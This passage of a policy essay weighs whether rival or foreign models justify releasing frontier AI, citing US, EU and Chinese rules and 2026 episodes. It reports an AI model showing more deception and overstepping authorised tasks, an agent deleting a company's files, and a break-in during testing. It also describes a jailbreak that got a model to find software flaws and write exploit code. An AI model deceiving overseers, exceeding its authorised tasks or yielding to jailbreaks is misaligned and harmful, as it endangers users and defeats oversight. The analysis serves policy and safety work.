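Part of this claim is the break-even test in reverse. Suppose a company's model does half as much harm per use as its rivals' models, so that 100 units of use do 50 units of harm. If the company withdraws the model, harm rises to 60 if 60 units of use move to rivals, but falls to 40 if only 40 do. Withdrawing the model therefore increases harm only if more than half of its use moves to rivals.

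But a company that pauses development usually keeps selling its last model, so most customers would stay until rivals offered better ones. A short pause would therefore hurt the company much less than readers might infer from Anthropic's argument, though a permanent one could hurt it badly.

The claim about influence is harder to test. According to GovAI, safety frameworks like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. This supports Anthropic's view that a leading developer can shape the rules for everyone. But early versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, so it gained this influence while still promising to stop alone if necessary. Governments that draw on company policies may also copy weaker versions.

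Better evidence would come from what happens after a company holds back. Its customers, researchers and investors may stay or leave, possibly for less careful firms, and its competitors may tighten their own safeguards or speed up. The case for continuing is weak if customers stay and competitors tighten their safeguards, but Anthropic is probably right if customers and staff leave quickly for firms with poor safeguards.

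OpenAI's recent precautions are a small test of the claim that careful firms can't afford to act alone. In August 2026 the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. Two weeks is too short to reveal much. Its new monitoring should be more informative, because it adds about 20 percent to computing costs, according to Constantin, and OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. If OpenAI keeps its competitive position for a year or two while bearing a cost its competitors avoid, the claim will be harder to defend.

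Both companies say they would prefer rules that bind everyone. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for "pacing the frontier" through joint action by developers and governments. Such rules would answer the objection to stopping alone, at least for the companies they covered.

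### Who must prove what in the American proposals

American lawmakers are far from agreeing on rules of this kind. A June 2026 executive order ruled out mandatory licensing, and opponents have blocked a bill that would have given the government 45 days of access to a model before its release.

The other proposals differ mainly in who has to prove what. The Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models and would also impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, Stan reported. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, relies on published safety policies and outside auditors (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). A draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October, according to The Next Web. The Ban Superintelligence Act, from Bernie Sanders, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Greg Casar, would create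 a Department of Artificial Intelligence to issue permits (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*).

| Proposal | Who must prove what | What officials could inspect or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | The government judges a model unsafe, and the developer can challenge this in federal court | Could block a release, but negotiators disagree about who runs the tests |
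| FRONTIER Act | Large developers must follow a safety framework they have published | Would receive incident reports and license the auditors who examine the largest developers |
| Anthropic's draft | The government must show a court that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Could block a model if the court agrees |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | A developer needs a permit to work on "advanced" AI | Would have full access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for the worst violations |

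As in the coal cases, the burden of proof could decide the outcome. Suppose testers think there is a 30 percent chance that a new model would let a small group cause a catastrophe. An official could refuse a permit because the developer hasn't ruled out the danger. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would probably lose in court, because a 30 percent chance is unlikely to count as an imminent catastrophe. The draft also fits poorly with Anthropic's own policy, which recommends requiring developers to make a strong argument for safety.

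As reported, none of the four proposals directs officials to consider whether people could get a similar model elsewhere, though this could still affect decisions under each of them.

Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could tell the court that its model creates no new risk because an equivalent is already available to download. The government would then have to prove both that the model is dangerous and that it adds to the existing danger. If the court accepted this defence repeatedly, each release it allowed could be used to justify the next.

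A duty of care raises the different question of whether a developer can defend weak safeguards by pointing out that its competitors have nothing better. American courts have long treated common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about barges lost in a storm, the court held the tug owners responsible for not supplying working radios that could have received weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied them at the time. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. If Congress wants the same principle to apply to AI developers, putting it in the bill would be safer than leaving it to judges.

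How the FRONTIER Act treats outside supply would depend on details that the Commerce Department has yet to write. Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework covering catastrophic risks and deployment decisions. If a developer's framework allowed it to relax safeguards when a rival did, it could do so without breaking the law. The department could prevent this through its minimum requirements for frameworks, for instance by including a fixed baseline. The bill would license auditors rather than models, so an auditor could find that a company had broken its own rules but would have no say in whether those rules were good enough.

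The Ban Superintelligence Act would require a permit much earlier, when a developer starts work on an advanced model. When only finished models are reviewed, a company can use a model internally, or lose its weights to thieves, before anyone has approved it. Earlier permits would avoid that problem, but they would bind only developers within reach of American law, so foreign developers could continue. How long a refusal delayed those developers would depend on how much they rely on learning from American models. The secretary of the new department could also redefine "advanced" as the technology changed, so work a developer had already begun could later require a permit.

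The power to inspect may be as important as the power to refuse. OpenAI can't look inside a competitor's systems to check its safeguards, and Anthropic can't easily learn whether a competitor is about to match its best model. An official with access to all the leading developers could find out both. Of the four proposals, the Ban Superintelligence Act would give officials the most access for this purpose. Auditors under the FRONTIER Act might do something similar if one firm examined several developers and could share its findings with the government.

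### How European and Chinese rules treat models already on the market

The EU's AI Act compares new models with existing ones for the opposite purpose, to impose extra duties. These duties apply to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer that says its model is no more capable than its rivals' best is therefore giving a reason to apply those duties to it.

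This definition has a moving baseline too. As the frontier advances, a model that once matched it may no longer count as high-impact, even though it is as dangerous as before. The act partly prevents this by presuming that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has high-impact capabilities. A developer can try to rebut the presumption but has to supply the arguments. The European Commission can evaluate a model and, if necessary, restrict it or order the developer to withdraw it from the market, but it doesn't approve each model in advance.

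A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the act lets developers that sign it do less testing if they can show that a new model is at least about as safe as a suitable reference model. They must know enough about the reference model to make the comparison, which is easier with their own earlier models than with a competitor's closed one. The reference model's risks must also be acceptable, so a developer can't use this exemption merely because a rival has released something worse.

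China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, set a fixed standard for services offered to the public. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register before launch. Under the accompanying technical standard, at least 90 percent of the chatbot's answers to a sample of test questions must be acceptable, so a company can't pass by showing that a rival's chatbot is worse. The tests mostly cover illegal or politically sensitive content and put much less emphasis on catastrophic risks. The government can also block foreign services that don't comply, so it has less need to accept foreign supply as inevitable.

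Chinese export policy takes existing supply into account, since the October draft exempts technology that is already public. But if a company publishes a model before officials act, they can no longer restrict it, and other companies can cite it as a new baseline.

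## Deciding on a frontier model release

When the American government wanted to stop a frontier model in June 2026, it had no licensing law, so it used export controls. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and was available only to a few trusted organisations for finding and fixing weaknesses in software. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either version without an export licence. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in time, so it shut both versions off for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

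### What the government feared and what Anthropic changed

The department cited a rule on exports that carry an "unacceptable risk" of use by foreign military intelligence, according to 赵 in *当Fable 5全球下架，GLM 5.2逼近Opus 4.8“意义重大”*. It acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

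The government gave way in two steps. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls completely. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on future releases and report malicious activity, according to a letter from the commerce secretary described in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. Anthropic also promised to let government testers examine major new models and their safeguards before release.

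Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic described no change to the underlying model. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### Was the order justified?

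Anthropic's main objection was that the jailbreak revealed nothing new. It tested eight other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Kimi K2.7 was the most important, because its developer is Chinese and the American government can't order it to stop. If Anthropic's tests were sound, what the Amazon researchers had found added almost no risk.

But the jailbreak was also evidence about the safeguards, which kept the public from using Mythos-level hacking abilities that no outside model could match. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Officials therefore had to judge how likely a wider bypass was, and Anthropic's comparison with weaker models doesn't help with that. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* offers better evidence.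 It reports that outside testers, including the American and British governments, had helped to attack the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. That favours Anthropic, although a pause of a few days to check the Amazon report would have been easy to defend.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, accept that a hostile actor could gain a real advantage over fragile financial systems and infrastructure if such a model's safeguards failed. They still oppose the order, because it taught foreign governments and companies that they can lose access to American AI overnight. They also see Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 within days of the order as a response to it. The order may have influenced how Z.ai advertised the model, but training a model like that takes more than a few days, so it would have appeared anyway.

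The order was also poorly targeted. It could have let an American criminal keep access while cutting off a hospital in Japan. According to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026), institutions in about 15 countries had been using Mythos to find their own weaknesses, and Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for help instead. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out that withholding a model delays only those who can't get something similar elsewhere. Most hospitals fit that description better than foreign intelligence agencies do.

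### Where the users went

Most of the programmers who lost Fable 5 seem to have gone back to Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.8. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 developers who used Fable 5 during its first three days. In those days, 82 percent of the code changes they made with Claude's help named Fable 5. During the suspension, 75 percent named Opus 4.8. The developers proposed about five changes a day, slightly more than before Fable 5 came out.

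They also gained little measurable benefit from the better model. With Fable 5 available, the share of changes that entered a project within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher, which could easily be chance. But this is a weak measure of benefit, because nearly all changes were accepted anyway. In a sample that Hua checked, developers themselves had accepted 95 percent of the changes.

After Fable 5 returned, only 27 percent of the group's changes named it. This doesn't show that a refusal loses customers for good, because Anthropic had limited how much subscribers could use the model and then begun charging extra for it, and the new classifier was sending some programming work to Opus 4.8. Hua's data also can't show how many developers used a rival's model, because the study identified models from a line that Anthropic's programming tool adds.

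Evidence of a move to Chinese models comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch between hundreds of models. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports that Chinese models on the service processed 25 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) in the last week of June, more than twice as many as at the end of May. But Chinese models had already overtaken American ones several times since February, and the leading ones cost about a twentieth as much as Anthropic's newest. Coinbase, for one, switched to save money.

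*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's data, concludes that Z.ai took most of the share Anthropic lost. Anthropic's share of traffic fell from 20.7 percent in the week of the order to 17.6 percent in the last week of June, while Z.ai's rose to 6.7 percent. Yet the combined share of the five Chinese companies in the study fell slightly, from 67.6 to 65.8 percent. Z.ai therefore probably took much of its gain from other Chinese companies, which could have happened without the order, since GLM-5.2 came out that month. Anthropic's share was 19.1 percent before Fable 5 appeared, so about half of its fall reversed the gain from that launch.

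OpenRouter's customers also switch more easily than most. On balance, the main substitute for the suspended model was its approved predecessor, not outside supply. However, a suspension of less than three weeks is weak evidence of what would happen in a year, and few companies had built anything on a model that was three days old.

### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the problems reportedly included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

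OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models, but this did not make GPT-6.1 Astra safer. The rival models would have been a reason to release it only if they behaved even worse than GPT-6.1 Astra and their users would have switched. Most of GPT-6.1 Astra's users would more likely have come from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was already selling. Other models' capabilities did matter in the Fable 5 dispute, because the government was worried about what attackers might gain.

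Holding the model back doesn't seem to have cost OpenAI its position. On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which beat GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's index of general ability. By 17 November, Epoch AI had found OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to be roughly level with Fable 5.2. OpenAI may have lost sales, but it had kept developing new models, so this case doesn't show what happens to a company that stops developing them.

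### Which harms can outside supply replace?

**Harm to consumers.** The oversight argument works best for harms to consumers. If a patient gets medical advice from a careful licensed model instead of a careless foreign one, approval has reduced the harm. This category also includes mistakes a model makes while customers are using it, such as an AI agent deleting a company's files, because another agent might have done the same. The break-even test applies to these harms much as it does to gambling.

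People who deliberately misuse models can also switch suppliers, but they tend to choose the one that watches them least. Commey separates sophisticated adversaries, who can find a substitute, from opportunists, who attack mainly because a tool is easy to get. In Commey's model, if a group obtains substitutes at a rate of λ a year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). For adversaries who take a year on average to find one, λ is 1, so the chance after one year is about 37 percent. A year after release, the model would therefore add only about 37 percent of its usefulness to what these adversaries would have had without it, but all of its usefulness for opportunists who would never have found a substitute.

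**Accidents at the developer.** The break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased model, according to MacRumors (2026), and did not depend on customers using either model. If a Chinese developer runs equally risky tests, that risk adds to the risk from OpenAI's tests, so the availability of foreign models doesn't justify accepting this kind of harm. Refusing a release doesn't prevent such accidents, because the developer can keep using the model internally. A regulator who wants to prevent them has to set conditions for testing and internal use.

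A release makes distillation possible and may lead competitors to shorten their own tests. Both could make comparable models available from other developers sooner. Refusing a release can also help foreign rivals. Gordon reports that Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30 percent on the first trading day after the June order. The company advertised GLM-5.2 as a model that nobody could withdraw. The size of either effect is unknown, so a regulator should test several values.

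### Working through one application

Suppose a developer applies to release a model that is far better at hacking than any on the market. The numbers in this example are invented. The regulator looks twelve months ahead and counts only attacks that need the new abilities, since ordinary users would do about as much harm with the previous model.

1. **Does the activity continue after a refusal?** An equally capable outside model will arrive in six months. Until then, 100 would-be attackers can do nothing of this kind. Afterwards, each does one unit of harm a month.
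2. **Does approval draw them away from outside supply?** Once both models exist, 10 of the 100 would use the licensed one.
3. **Is the licensed model less harmful?** Its safeguards hold each attacker to 0.2 units of harm a month, a harm ratio of 20 percent.
4. **How much use does approval add?** For the first six months, all 100 attackers use the licensed model because nothing else is good enough. That is 600 attacker-months of added use, against only 60 of displaced use later.
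5. **Can the regulator enforce the conditions?** The example assumes that the developer maintains its safeguards and blocks new jailbreaks quickly.

The displacement share is 60/660, or 9 percent. That is below the harm ratio, so approval fails the test. The totals confirm it:

Harm after refusal = 100 × 1 × 6 = 600

Harm after approval = (100 × 0.2 × 6) + (90 × 1 × 6) + (10 × 0.2 × 6) = 672

Approval would become the less harmful choice if the outside model were less than about 3.4 months away, if more than 25 of the attackers would switch, or if the safeguards cut the harm ratio below 9 percent. Weak enforcement makes approval worse. If attackers shared a jailbreak that doubled the harm ratio to 40 percent, approval would lead to 804 units of harm.

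### Comparing four decisions

A regulator could also delay the release for six months, or let only vetted users have the model for six months before releasing it to everyone. Comparing these options requires some more invented numbers:

- If vetted defenders get the model first, the flaws they fix prevent a quarter of the attacks in months 7 to 12.
- General release reaches more defenders, so their fixes prevent a third of those attacks.
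- Refusal and delay give defenders no head start and prevent none.
- Despite the vetting, some access leaks out during the vetted period, causing 2 units of harm a month.
- The new model causes accidents that it wouldn't have caused without a release. These do 3 units of harm a month when everyone has it and 1 when only vetted users do.

| Units of harm | Refusal | Six-month delay | Vetted users first | General release |
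|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, months 1–6 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 120 |
| Misuse, months 7–12 | 600 | 552 | 414 | 368 |
| Accidents from the release | 0 | 18 | 24 | 36 |
| Total | 600 | 570 | 450 | 524 |

Releasing the model to vetted users first does the least harm here. Although general release failed the simpler test, it now does less harm than refusal because defenders can use the model too.

The capability lag affects the ranking most. With the other inputs unchanged, general release is best if the outside model is less than about three months away, and refusal for the whole year is best if it is more than about nine months away. In between, releasing to vetted users first is best. Recent estimates of the lag in hacking ability are four to seven months, which is within that middle range, though the range's limits would move if the other inputs changed.

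The value of the head start depends on how well defenders use it. If they fixed nothing that mattered, a plain delay would be best, with 570 units compared to 588 for vetted release. General release would be better than vetted release if it let defenders prevent nearly half of the later attacks instead of a third.

Pressure on rivals could also change the choice. General release's total would rise from 524 to 596 if it brought the outside model forward by one month, making it almost as bad as refusal. Refusal would beat vetted release only if accidents were more than seven times as harmful. Serious behavioural problems are a good reason to hold a model back, because neither vetting its users nor pointing to foreign models makes it behave better.

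The share of attackers who would switch to the licensed model hardly matters, because vetted release ranks first whether none or all of them switch. Supporters of the oversight argument rely mostly on people moving to the supervised product, but in this example the benefit comes mainly from the defenders.

The table leaves out the benefits to ordinary users, who have to wait six months under vetted release. General release does 74 more units of harm than vetted release, so it is the better choice if six months of wider use is worth more than that. If the regulator is mainly afraid of one enormous attack, it should compare the probability of such an attack under each option instead of the average harm.

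Commey compared a similar set of policies for open-weight models, including permanent controlled access and early access for defenders. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, early access for defenders followed by public release was best in 31 percent, and permanent controlled access in 18 percent. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Permanent controlled access was best in 8 percent of combinations with narrower ranges and 32 percent with wider ones. That sensitivity is a good reason for a regulator to publish its inputs along with its decision.

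### What the staged releases of 2026 suggest

Several developers have already released models in stages. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to an earlier version of Mythos in April, about two months before it released Fable 5 to the public. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request before launching it broadly in July.

OpenAI used both delay and vetting for GPT-6 Astra. In August it couldn't rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's Critical level of hacking ability, so it expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released the model with stronger protections on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*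 (2026), selected organisations got the model first and paying customers were due to follow within days; only a small group of testers kept access to its strongest hacking abilities.

The August delay was more useful than the one in the table, because the developer used the time to improve the product. The few days between the first customers and the rest were probably too short to help defenders much. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender finishes preparing before an adversary finds a substitute and before public release:

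chance = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and τ is the length of the head start in years. At Commey's illustrative rates, a defender needs about five months on average and an adversary just over a year. The chance of success is then 5 percent with a one-week head start, 32 percent with two months and 60 percent with six months. A longer head start helps less if adversaries are quick. If they needed three months on average and defenders needed two years, even an unlimited head start would succeed only 11 percent of the time.

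Limiting access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities matters more than the few days, because it gives defenders a long head start with those dangerous abilities while everyone else can use the rest of the model. Anthropic did something similar by selling Fable 5 to the public and keeping Mythos 5 for trusted partners. A developer can separate access this way only while it controls the model and its safeguards work.

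After a flaw is found, someone also has to check the report and write a fix. MacRumors reports that Apple, one of Anthropic's Mythos partners, limited submissions to its programme that pays researchers for reporting flaws because it was struggling with the volume. More early access wouldn't help a company in that position, which would need more people to check reports and write fixes.

Someone also has to choose the vetted users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". His worry is fair, because officials could favour large or friendly companies and leave out small defenders. The Economist adds that if regulators held back several generations of models, the few with access would gain great power, and the eventual release would cause a sudden shock. A regulator can reduce both problems by publishing the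 criteria and end date for early access, and extending that date only for a stated reason.

### What the licence should record

Regulators can learn whether the oversight argument held only if they write down their predictions before the release and collect the data to check them. A licence for the model in the example should require records of the following:

1. **The expected lag.** The regulator should name the tests that will decide whether an outside model has caught up, predict a date, and run those tests on each important new model. It should also note any evidence that a rival copied the licensed model.
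2. **What users would otherwise have used.** The developer should survey a sample of customers about which model they used before and how much they used it. A count of new accounts would mix people who left a Chinese model with people who simply upgraded.
3. **Harm per use.** Independent testers should try the same dangerous requests on the licensed model, its predecessor and the best outside model. They need the version that customers will actually get. British government testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, but couldn't properly check the final safeguards after OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.
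4. **Misuse and jailbreaks.** For each serious case, the developer should record what the attacker gained and whether an outside model could have provided it. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easily someone could use them and how easy they are to find. The first score should compare the model with tools the regulator can't restrict, not with other licensed models.
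5. **Accidents.** The developer should report cases in which the model exceeded its instructions, including those during internal testing.
6. **The head start.** Vetted users should report how many serious flaws they found, how many they fixed and how long customers took to install the fixes.

If more suitable defenders apply than the developer can serve at first, the regulator could admit them in random order. It could then compare those who got access early with those who waited, and any large difference would probably be due to the model. Without this comparison, if six months passed without an attack, the regulator couldn't tell whether the head start had worked or nobody had been planning one.

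Keeping these records reduces privacy somewhat. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and says this policy hurts its relations with customers. For most items on the list, a regulator could rely on totals and samples, and ask for individual conversations only when it investigates a serious incident.

### When to withdraw it

The licence should also state in advance what would lead the regulator to suspend or withdraw it. Good reasons would include:

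- a jailbreak that unlocks a dangerous ability no outside model offers, if the developer can't block it within days;
- repeated cases in which the model goes beyond its authorised tasks in real systems;
- vetted users passing their access on to others;
- the developer hiding incidents or refusing tests;
- outside models falling much further behind than the regulator predicted, while attackers keep misusing the licensed one.

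The regulator should not treat an outside model catching up as a reason to withdraw the licence, because once anyone can download an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, withdrawal may push customers towards it. The regulator should then check whether the licence still draws users away from that model, and consider relaxing conditions that no longer prevent any harm.

The regulator could withdraw a model in stages. It could first have the developer block the dangerous function, then suspend general access, and cut off vetted defenders only if they are part of the problem. In June, Anthropic had to shut off the defenders and the public together, and some American defenders waited two weeks to get Mythos 5 back. According to Noqta, the letter that ended the controls allowed the government to restore them if "circumstances change". That condition is too vague for companies that build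 on the model to plan around. A published list of reasons for withdrawal, with a notice period in cases that aren't urgent, would let them plan.
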